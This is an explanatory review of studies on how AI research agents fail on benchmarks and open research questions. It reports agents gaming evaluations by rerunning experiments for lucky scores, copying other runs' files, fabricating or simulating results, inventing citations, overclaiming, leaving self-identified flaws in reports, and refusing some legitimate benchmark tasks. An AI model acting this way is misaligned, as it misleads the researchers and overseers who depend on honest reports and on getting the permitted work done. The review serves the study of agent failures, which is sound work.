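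METR's graph of human scores also continues to 64 hours, although no one worked for more than eight. Each later point is the best result among several people, up to eight of them at 64 hours. These points don't show how one person would use more time, so the improvement within the first eight hours is the better evidence that people build on their earlier work.

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 reached 26.6%. In a longer run, o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours.

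The scores by type of requirement show that people, like agents, scored much lower for code that runs than for correct code. The humans' score for code that runs was about 28% of their score for correct code, compared with 29% for o1 and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the agents attempted 20 papers and the humans' figures cover only three. Even the best human attempts got few results to match, though o1 got none.

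People can also stop early. The human attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours, and Starace and colleagues left it out of the 48-hour comparison. A labeller might have called this premature termination if an agent had done it. But the participants worked part-time within a four-week window, which may have closed before this one could do more.

Both studies compared agents working alone with experts who could use AI assistants. The clearest difference is that the experts kept improving their work for hours, while the agents either stopped or carried on without getting much further.

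### Newer models

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of pass-or-fail results on the seven tasks, lists success rates of 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.3-Codex has a rate of 25%, while the older GPT-5 has 38%. At 97%, there are very few failed runs to label, but passing runs could still include bad habits, since an agent can pass while leaving half its GPUs idle.

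*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) extends PaperBench's approach to other sciences, with 93 tasks in areas such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Agents get a paper and specialised simulation software, and must submit a workflow that reproduces one of the paper's key results. The graders delete any results the agent saved, run the workflow from scratch and score only the new results. The best of ten agents, GPT-6-Astra, averaged 59.1% but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks.

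The average agent scored 62.7% for setting up the scientific model, 61.8% for running it and 42.9% for validation (analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim). On PaperBench, most of the lost points came when the graders tried to run the code. The newer agents mostly get their code to run but then produce wrong or unsupported results. The comparison is only a rough measure of progress, because the newer agents' tasks come from different fields and each covers a key experiment instead of a whole paper.

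In a *PaperBenchX* task on coupling light into a chip, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running the simulations but only 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the highest score for its model of the device, but its simulation returned "not a number", the value software gives when a calculation breaks down. The task has 39 variants, and Wu, Tu and colleagues recommend checking a single case before running them all. In a smartphone antenna task, GPT-6-Astra defined an important length as a parameter but never used it in the model. These mistakes don't necessarily cause a crash, so a labeller who reads only the error messages could miss them.

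Some agents still stopped early and left nothing to grade. Others submitted saved results that the graders couldn't regenerate, or used information about the test that they weren't supposed to have. *PaperBenchX* gives no counts for these failures, but it reports that Fable 5 refused to do 13 of the 93 tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 11.

Most runs were much longer than the few minutes some GPT-4o runs lasted on MLE-bench. Agents worked for 5.6 hours on average, and half the tasks had a limit of seven hours or less. In a sample of 200 trajectories from four models, running the scientific software took 52% to 63% of the time. But longer runs weren't better. On the antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 15.3% in 1,024 turns, while GPT-6-Astra scored 43.5% in 187. Wu, Tu and colleagues suggest that long runs may reflect repeated trial and error, or an agent continuing with a badly specified workflow.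 That sounds a lot like the loops Parikh described two years earlier.

### How often the failures happen

A single trajectory, such as one in which an agent with 24 hours ended its run after five minutes, is enough to show that a failure can happen. Finding the same failure on several benchmarks makes it less likely that one odd task caused it. However, MLE-bench and PaperBench are not fully independent, because eight people worked on both papers and may have looked for the same things. METR's observation that agents used their GPUs badly is more useful as an independent check.

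Frequency is much harder to judge from a few logs. Suppose someone reads n randomly chosen logs and finds no example of some behaviour. With 95% confidence, the behaviour's true rate is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five logs this is 45%, for ten it is 26%, and for 50 it is 6%. If Chan and colleagues read five logs from the runs with a second GPU (they say "several"), nearly half of those runs could have used the second GPU. The formula also assumes the logs were chosen at random. People who want to understand a bad result will open the worst runs first, which have more failures than average.

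Transcript descriptions can't show which failure is the most common, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. It is easy to see that a log ends after five minutes, but finding a parameter that the agent defined and never used takes careful reading. Early stopping may come up so often in these papers partly because it is easy to spot.

A program could supply the missing numbers for some failures by recording how long each run lasted, whether the agent ever called the checking tool and how busy the GPUs were. METR's published transcripts would allow some of this for RE-Bench's agents, but not for the human experts, because METR has no minute-by-minute record of what they did.

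## Case studies of agents given open research questions

Tasks in MLE-bench and RE-Bench specify what the agent has to improve. A researcher with an open question also has to decide what to try, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up on an idea. Three studies from 2026 left some or all of these decisions to agents and examined a small number of runs closely.

### Two unpublished papers

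*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the grader has spent months on the same question.

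Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and mention only the one that is accepted.

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, and measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about rows of a table after seeing labelled examples. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and the alarm had to use a property specific to models like TabPFN.

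Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model, and access to GPUs, its own Linux machine and the web. Each could check its remaining time and money at any point, and could start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own context. One subagent acted as a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. People stepped in to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

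The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject). The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and solved every technical problem except the scaffold bug. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of eleven expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Huang and colleagues reported this as the most common failure for Claude-1 in 2023, but it explains almost none of what went wrong here.

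### Five failure modes

The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't rule out every other approach. Most of the test data also came from artificial changes to real datasets. The agent's fallback, an alarm based on the model's confidence, scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

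The agents also responded uncreatively to flaws in their research design. In the personality run, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. It had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could go up without any deeper change in personality. Its review subagent criticized both the choice of traits and the word counts. David Africa, the grader, would have accepted traits from an established personality model. The agent ran some stronger experiments that the subagent asked for, but it mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

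Poor backtracking is clearest in the TabPFN run. When the last of the six approaches failed, the agent had more than 100 hours left. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject", but never went back to looking for a new kind of detector. It could have given the question to subagents with no information about the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required a paper and offered no way to abstain, which may have pushed the agent towards a negative result. The personality agent did test a new method for nine hours during the extra day, but the method failed.

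Both agents also used their resources poorly. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human text are bad at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

The last failure mode is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early on and later ignores it. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. This example is a little unfair to the agent, because the scaffold let a subagent waive the minimum exploration time. But both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review, and one agent never used its paid credit for the best outside review tool.

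Kirgis and colleagues blame instruction drift on how the agent's context is compressed during a long run. A scaffold bug may have contributed, because it forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and each reset lost some context. The researchers think the resets mattered little, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets. But both runs had resets, so comparing them can't show how an uninterrupted agent would have done.

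### The repeat with another model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures. The new agent again ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions and contributed nothing new, though it did find and use a dataset with a real shift.

Its budget problem was the opposite of the earlier one. It spent most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing, with nearly 100 hours remaining. "Poor resource awareness" describes both cases, but they need opposite fixes, because encouraging an agent to spend more might help the first and would make the second worse.

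The repeat makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenClaw caused the failures. The instructions could still have contributed, because the Codex agent received nearly all the same ones. Some experts thought the original system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness could fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. However, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had used a similar set-up with an older model in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), and that agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. This kind of scaffold can therefore support a long project, at least when the goal is clear.

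### Who read the logs

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), but their own views could still have affected what they noticed. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely any time soon, and Kirgis and colleagues say they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about the cause of the second failure mode. Some called it a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on a belief and couldn't take in feedback.

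The graders weren't neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were coauthors of the study. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen, though he said he wouldn't include this comment in a real review. Still, his main objections, such as the circular word count, don't depend on preferring his own approach.

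Kirgis and colleagues released the logs of the personality run so that others can check their interpretation. They held back the detailed TabPFN logs because the original paper wasn't public yet. The best examples of poor judgement and poor backtracking come from the TabPFN run, so readers can't check them against the detailed logs.

### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents less freedom and a clearer measure of success. Its tasks were built from five papers recognized at 2025 conferences. Each task kept the paper's data, evaluation code and existing baseline methods, but removed the new method it proposed. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which mostly pose the same problem on different datasets or in different settings.

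An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 for each run. It beat the baseline on the main sub-task in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The one success was on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models, where Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement. That figure seems to be an average over two versions of the metric. By their figures, the agent beat the baseline by about 31% on one version (0.589 against 0.448) and fell about 8% short on the other (0.525 against 0.573).

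From the logs of more than 35 runs, including some with other scaffolds, they drew seven categories:

- **Overconfidence in weak hypotheses.** The agent commits to a method without basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline. In a reinforcement-learning task, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.
- **Optimisation and myopia.** It keeps adjusting minor settings when the results call for a larger change.
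- **Non-comparable experiments.** It changes several things at once, or changes the evaluation, and can't tell what helped.
- **Impatience and premature convergence.** It keeps patching the first approach that runs. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method was a variation on the same recipe, though the agents gave them different names.
- **Poor time and resource management.** It starts expensive jobs before checking that the code is correct, or leaves no time for grading.
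- **Parallel experiment collapse.** It loses track of experiments running at the same time.
- **Context-length limits.** It makes more mistakes as the record grows, and summaries drop things it needs.

Two of the logs show why "impatience" is an imprecise label. In one run, using a version of the scaffold that allowed parallel experiments, the agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. In another run, Claude Code noticed that a training job's log had stopped updating at 12:57, decided that the output was probably buffered, and was still waiting after ten that evening. The first agent looks impatient and the second far too patient, but neither found out whether its training was making progress.

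Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether ideas or execution limited the agents more. They gave the agent a short description of the method they had removed. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the component meant to generate training data produced none. The agent scored 71, against 4,101 for the original method. The researchers concluded that execution limited the agents more than ideas did.

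With the hint, the agent averaged 53% of the original papers' scores and completed 56% of the sub-tasks, compared with 39% and 26.5% without it. The hinted figures appear to come from a single run per task, so luck could explain the difference, but better ideas may have helped.

The table's seven categories don't include cheating, although Garikaparthi and colleagues found it in some runs. In an early run, Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk and copied files from other agents' runs. In another run, it reported the best numbers from two incompatible versions of a model as if one method had achieved both.

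### A pipeline with six modules

In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested whether models could go from an idea to a finished paper with little scaffolding. They built six modules on Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas, form hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, revise the project and outline the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. The modules exchanged work through files in a shared folder.

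Of the four ideas that went through the pipeline, three failed and the fourth led to a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Trehan and Chopra list six failure modes. The first is **bias towards training data**, where models used familiar tools despite instructions to use others. One agent kept reinstalling an abandoned software library for the card game Hanabi because it blamed unrelated errors on the newer one. The second is **implementation drift**, where an agent replaces the proposed method with something simpler when the work gets hard. One project was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a search over possible actions. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and Claude Code then dropped the search and wrote a more standard algorithm.

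**Memory and context problems** made agents invent new settings instead of using those in the plan. **Overexcitement** made them announce success when the experiment had plainly failed. In one project, a bug zeroed the rewards that the system was supposed to learn from, and the baseline performed 95% below its published level. The agent still reported that its method had matched the baseline, which was true but meaningless because the baseline itself had failed.

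The last two are **insufficient domain intelligence**, meaning a lack of the practical knowledge that papers leave out, and **weak scientific taste**. As an example of weak taste, the search project used a test environment so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe, so the experiment couldn't show whether one was better. The agent also ran the experiment with only one random seed.

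The successful project began as an attempt to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The method missed 85% to 98% of them. The revision module then changed the project into a study of why the method failed, and found that well-trained models often refuse in nearly the same words every time, which the detector classifies as safe behaviour.

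Both agents reported a failed method as a negative result, but one paper was accepted and the other received the lowest possible grade. The venues and reviewers were very different, which could account for much of the gap. But the jailbreak paper also explained the failure and limited its claim to the version it had tested, whereas the TabPFN paper drew a general conclusion from a few failures. Retreating to a negative result isn't a research failure in itself, so a labeller has to check whether the evidence supports that result.

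### Which categories are new

The three lists contain 18 categories under 18 different names. Most of them fit into six groups, though some could go in more than one:

| What goes wrong | Shadow evaluations | ResearchGym | Six-module pipeline | Earlier equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what the evidence supports | Misjudging the bar | Overconfidence; non-comparable experiments | Overexcitement; weak scientific taste | Partly misread results |
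| Answering criticism with caveats | Uncreative responses | None | None | None |
| Staying with a failing approach | Poor backtracking | Impatience; myopia | None | Getting stuck on the first approach |
| Misusing time, money or machines | Poor resource awareness | Poor resource management; parallel collapse | None | Timeout, resource exhaustion, premature termination |
| Losing track of instructions or earlier work | Instruction drift | Context-length limits | Memory problems; training-data bias | Token length, loss of task context |
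| Replacing or mishandling the method | None | None | Implementation drift; insufficient domain intelligence | Partly bad plan |

Misjudging whether a result is worth publishing is a new failure because earlier benchmarks had fixed success criteria. An agent in a Kaggle competition needs to know only whether its model scores well, not whether it is interesting. Answering criticism with caveats is also new, because narrowing a claim doesn't improve a leaderboard score. Weak scientific taste is new too, at least when it means choosing a test that can't answer the question.

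Implementation drift, in which an agent replaces a complicated method with a simpler one, is a less obvious example of a failure new to open research. In a Kaggle competition, the replacement may be sensible, and the score will show whether it was. But when the complicated method is what the project is studying, replacing it defeats the project's purpose, even if the simpler method works perfectly.

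Most of the remaining categories repeat older ones. In 2024, Parikh saw agents on RE-Bench retry their first approach, and Wu and colleagues had already labelled lost context and ignored instructions. "Poor resource awareness" covers both stopping too early, as in the Opus runs, and running out of money, as in the Codex run. ResearchGym adds the fewest new categories, probably because its agents still had a score to improve.

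The five failure modes from the shadow evaluations are related. In the TabPFN run, the agent gave up on its ideas too early, defended that decision against its reviewers, and didn't return to exploration, so it had money left over. A labeller looking for one root cause might choose giving up too early and treat the rest as consequences. If that's right, a scaffold that forced the agent to spend its whole budget would probably produce a longer version of the same paper. Kirgis and colleagues expect the same result from giving the agent more time.

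### What expert graders add

The original authors are unusually well placed to judge whether a plan could have worked. Nguyen wrote that the internal signals the TabPFN agent tried don't work in his experience either. The agent was therefore right to drop them, but it mistakenly concluded that nothing else would work. Both graders also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. A reader without that experience could easily have blamed the initial plan.

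Experts can also recognise old work under a new name. Nguyen identified the TabPFN agent's fallback alarm as either an existing method or part of another one. Someone who didn't know the literature would not be able to tell this from any log.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the experts, including the hand-picked traits and a conclusion too broad to draw from six failed statistics. But they listed these flaws among many smaller complaints, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. The experts made clear which problems were fatal. It's uncertain how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

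### What two or fifteen runs cannot show

Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including two pilots and the Codex repeat, and graded two of them. That is too few to estimate how often each failure happens across research questions. Trehan and Chopra provide even less evidence about frequency, since they ran each idea only once or twice and didn't measure how often each failure occurred.

ResearchGym's one success in 15 runs gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 30% for the success rate. This interval is too narrow, because the runs are three attempts at each of five tasks, and attempts at the same task are likely to fail in similar ways.

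Small samples are especially weak evidence that something doesn't happen. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking (gaming the evaluation instead of doing the work) and no invented results in the final papers. By the formula used earlier for unread logs, two clean papers are compatible with a true rate as high as 78%. They also found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The final papers may therefore be clean more because of this checking than because the model rarely invents results.

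Other agents have been much less honest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. Neither achieved more than 15% of that technique's gain, adjusted for training time. Both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents had a score to improve, which gave them a reason to seek lucky results.

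Agents can misreport their work even when they have no score to optimize. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on scientists' unpublished research directions, in fields from plasma physics to scientific machine learning. No paper met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

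## Large collections of annotated trajectories

AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 trajectories that Fei and colleagues released in August 2026, is large enough to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. Its agents mostly got their code to run, then claimed more in their reports than their work supported.

### How AutoResearchEval works

Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 published papers and ended up with 100 tasks in seven sciences, from biology to geophysics. For most tasks, a language model extracted what researchers believed before the paper and what they couldn't yet explain. The agent sees only this and has to choose its own hypothesis and method. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a score to improve.

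The agents often use machine learning to study something else, so the failure rates may differ from those for machine-learning research alone. Some tasks are also poorly suited to an agent, such as one from a paper on whether a shared terminology for addictive foods would help research on food addiction. Each run had four hours, and it's hard to think of a computer experiment that would settle this question in that time. An agent that simulates an answer from its own assumptions shows one of the 45 failure patterns, but it has few better options.

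Each of eight agents attempted every task once. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. GPT-5-mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed fairly well with human experts (a kappa of 0.75 on individual patterns). It was told to list 25 to 40 separate problems per run. A program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems in total, fewer than ten about execution, or fewer than three about self-review, and the judge then had to find at least five more on its next attempt. A second pass matched the problems to the 45 patterns.

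Because of these quotas, the total number of labels is a poor measure of how badly an agent did. Opus 4.8 has the fewest (1,396) and Qwen3.7-Max the most (1,818), but the judge must find about 30 problems in every run, even a good one. It's safer to compare one pattern across agents.

### Stage and root cause

Every pattern has a place on two axes. One is the stage (ideation, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing, self-review or several at once). The other is what Fei and colleagues call the root cause, by which they mean a broad type of weakness, not the earliest error in a particular run. There are four:

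- **Scientific integrity (33.5% of labels).** The agent reaches its result by an unsound route or hides what went wrong.
- **Grounding (31.0%).** Its claims don't match its code, data or sources.
- **Cognitive depth (27.6%).** It searches or reasons shallowly, or fails to act on a problem it has found.
- **Engineering (7.9%).** Its code crashes, its numbers blow up or its files don't work.

Getting locked into one hypothesis at the start and endlessly adjusting minor settings later both count as a lack of depth. But the second axis also separates failures that are almost the same. When an agent notices evidence against its claim and keeps the claim anyway, the failure is classified under integrity if it happens during the analysis and under depth if it happens during self-review.

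These are the ten most frequent patterns, with simplified names:

| Rank | Pattern | Stage | Root cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-review finds a serious flaw, but the agent doesn't correct it | Self-review | Depth | 82.5% |
| 2 | Overclaiming, often with negative results left out | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% |
| 3 | The method doesn't support the conclusion | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% |
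| 4 | The code differs from the method the agent describes | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% |
| 5 | Circular validation or shortcuts | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% |
| 6 | The metric doesn't fit the research question | Ideation | Integrity | 68.1% |
| 7 | Self-review misses a fatal flaw | Self-review | Depth | 62.8% |
| 8 | The report omits critical limitations | Writing | Integrity | 62.2% |
| 9 | The conclusion ignores counterevidence from the analysis | Analysis | Integrity | 60.8% |
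| 10 | The agent's code and logs don't back up a claim | Writing | Grounding | 60.5% |

Fei and colleagues write that two failure patterns "rank among the top five", but by their own counts the two rank seventh and ninth. They use the claimed ranking to argue that failures concentrate in self-checking. The most common pattern fits this argument, but the next five concern claims, methods and metrics.

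In one of the table's two self-review patterns, the agent finds a serious flaw but doesn't correct it, and in the other it misses a serious flaw. The first occurs in 660 of the 800 runs and the second in 502, so at least 362 runs have both.

In one case of overclaiming, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent working on object detection reported a 9.8-fold improvement because its detector scored 0.15 and the standard one 0.015. The ratio is correct, but neither detector was usable, since a usable one scores well above 0.5 on that scale.

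### Flaws found and left in place

The set-up probably accounts for some of the 82.5%. Agents were prompted to finish by rereading the report as a sceptical reviewer and naming its weakest point. They had no instruction to revise the report afterwards, only a note on the output format to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak. The judge had a rule to flag any flaw that an agent named without correcting. Every study has a weakest point, so an agent could follow the prompt and still get this label.

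Many of the flaws were serious, though. In one chemistry run, Opus 4.8 reported an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between two mirror-image outcomes, compared with exactly 0.0 in its control. According to its review, the control gave zero by construction and single estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol. The conclusion still called the 2.0 figure "robust".

A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 3.5 Flash got this label in 60% of its runs, while every other agent got it in at least 82%. But Gemini also had the highest rates of overclaiming (88%) and of omitting critical limitations (79%). It may have left fewer known flaws in its reports because it did less to look for them.

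### A forecast with a broken baseline

One of the case studies follows an agent asked whether a small, interpretable model could beat a deep network at forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. The agent downloaded real energy data and split it in time order, so that the models trained only on data from before the test period. It trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and two generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The smaller additive model beat the LSTM by 22.4%, and the agent opened its abstract with this result.

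But the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from always predicting the average).

The LSTM removed less than 8% of the error that a constant guess would make. The agent noted that R² values above 0.6 are typical. The additive model's R² was about 0.28 if the 22.4% refers to squared error, or about 0.44 if it refers to the square root of that error. In either case, a normally trained LSTM would probably have beaten the additive model.

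In its review, the agent wrote that the central claim rested on a baseline that was "almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding uninterpretable. It didn't retrain the LSTM, add the simple comparison its review had asked for (a forecast that repeats the last observed value), or change the abstract.

Fei and colleagues present this as an example of a conclusion that doesn't account for counterevidence. It also fits their definitions of an uncorrected flaw, overclaiming and a missing baseline, so one badly trained network could receive four labels. That helps explain their average of 16 labels per run. They don't report how much time the agent had left, so it may have been too late to retrain the network, though rewriting the abstract would have taken seconds.

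### Engineering failures

Engineering failures account for 7.9% of labels, but faulty or unstable code affected 25.8% of runs, and broken or missing deliverables affected 25.1%. Label counts also don't reflect how much a failure affects the score. One Gemini run did largely sound work on chemical simulation but scored zero because its results file was missing two pairs of brackets, an error that counts the same as one overstated conclusion.

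The engineering category is also narrower than its name suggests, because premature termination counts as a lack of depth and code that doesn't implement the described method counts as a grounding failure. Moving both to engineering would raise its share to only about 13%.

### Unsupported claims and invented evidence

Fei and colleagues separate two kinds of grounding failure. An unsupported claim goes beyond what the agent did, for example by describing a method that its code doesn't implement. Invented evidence is a source, citation, procedure or result that doesn't exist. The table shows the total label counts for each kind across each agent's 100 runs. Unsupported claims include five patterns and invented evidence includes three, so one run can count several times.

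| Agent | Unsupported claims | Invented evidence | Invented results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 288 | 34 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 288 | 41 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 295 | 49 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 328 | 84 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 335 | 84 | 29 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 350 | 105 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 338 | 118 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 298 | 133 | 6 |

Unsupported claims are common in every agent, and the worst agent has only about a fifth more than the best. Invented evidence varies fourfold across agents, and invented results vary twelvefold. The last two columns need to be separate because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-5-mini, for example, rarely made up results but invented sources, citations and procedures more often than any other agent.

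The last column probably omits some hallucinated results. In one run, GPT-5-mini reported that a pruned network used 596 picojoules of energy, but its code had computed 1,191.4, the same as for the unpruned network. No run produced the 596 figure. The judge classified it as a claim unsupported by the code and logs, so it is counted in the first column instead.

Fei and colleagues expect unsupported claims to persist in stronger models. They argue that catching one takes no new ability, because the agent only has to compare its report with the files that contradict it, and both are in its working folder. The table fits this view, since even the agents that invent the least make nearly 300 unsupported claims per 100 runs.

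### The 80% figure in MLR-Bench

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher rate of fabrication, with coding agents producing fabricated or invalid experimental results in 80% of cases (eight out of ten tasks).

MLR-Bench has 201 open-ended tasks drawn from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences, but its experiments used only ten, mostly on trustworthy AI. The agent was Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The 95% Wilson interval for eight out of ten is about 49% to 94%, and it does not account for the tasks being hand-picked.

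A case counted if the reported results came from synthesised or placeholder data instead of from actually running the experiment. An LLM judge made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to the code and logs, identified the eight cases. Chen and colleagues don't say whether people confirmed all eight. Their ten human reviewers mainly read the generated papers and caught fewer cases than the judge did, though they noticed some suspicious numbers, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should have given about 0.5.

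The execution logs suggest that the fabrication often began with an error or a missing software package. The agent failed to fix the problem and generated simulated results instead, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to make up results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent prioritizes output that looks complete over output that is correct. The logs are stronger evidence for the sequence of events than for this motive, and there is no count of how many cases followed this sequence.

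A second analysis used stricter definitions. "Faked experimental results" meant made-up data or outcomes, or experiments the agent never performed, and "hallucinated methodology" meant a technique it proposed but never implemented. Models from the same two families flagged possible cases, and people checked the evidence. Both failures appeared in more than half of the ten papers by MLR-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and in nearly all of those by AI Scientist V2, another agent that writes whole papers. Human checking removes false alarms but doesn't find cases that both models missed.

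The judges' scores could also differ sharply. For soundness, Gemini gave MLR-Agent's papers 2.0 out of 10 and AI Scientist V2's papers 5.0, while Claude gave them 5.6 and 2.4, respectively.

Much of the difference between the rates of eight out of ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 5 in AutoResearchEval could come from what each study counts. AutoResearchEval classifies many experiments on made-up data as circular validation, which affected 68% of Sonnet 5's runs. Some of the difference is probably real improvement.

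### Is the problem in the model or the scaffold?

Fei and colleagues say most of the failures occur because agents don't check their work, revise it or question how they arrived at it. They attribute this weakness to the model rather than to any particular scaffold, because the same patterns recur in all eight agents. They also write that running one model in several scaffolds helped them separate the model's effects from the scaffold's, but none of their models ran in more than one scaffold.

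The six models in Claude Code can be compared with each other. The number of runs with trouble interacting with the computing environment, for instance, ranges from three for MiniMax-M3 to 29 for Qwen3.7-Max. In one run, Qwen started its experiments in the background, asked what it should focus on next, and ended its turn. Nobody was there to answer, and the scaffold killed the job. The other two agents are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini, which ran in Codex, stopped prematurely in 44 runs, compared with six to 23 for the models in Claude Code, and either the model or Codex could be responsible.

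The failures that all the agents share are the hardest to attribute to a cause. They appear in three scaffolds, so a quirk of one can't explain them. But all three scaffolds are general coding tools, and none stopped an agent from submitting a report that the agent itself had judged unsound in review. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could reject such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would change the scaffold, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether such changes would work.

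### TraceML: one model in two scaffolds

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 12 hours on Kaggle competitions in each of two scaffolds: Codex, which keeps editing a single solution, and MLEvolve, which grows a tree of candidate solutions. It then compared the agents with people, using public notebook histories.

The full collection has 4,465 human trajectories from 134 competitions, and 430 of these come from the seven competitions that the agents also attempted. The labels record what each edit did, its apparent purpose, its size and its effect on the score. There is no label for failure, so an agent's weaknesses show up only as differences from what people do.

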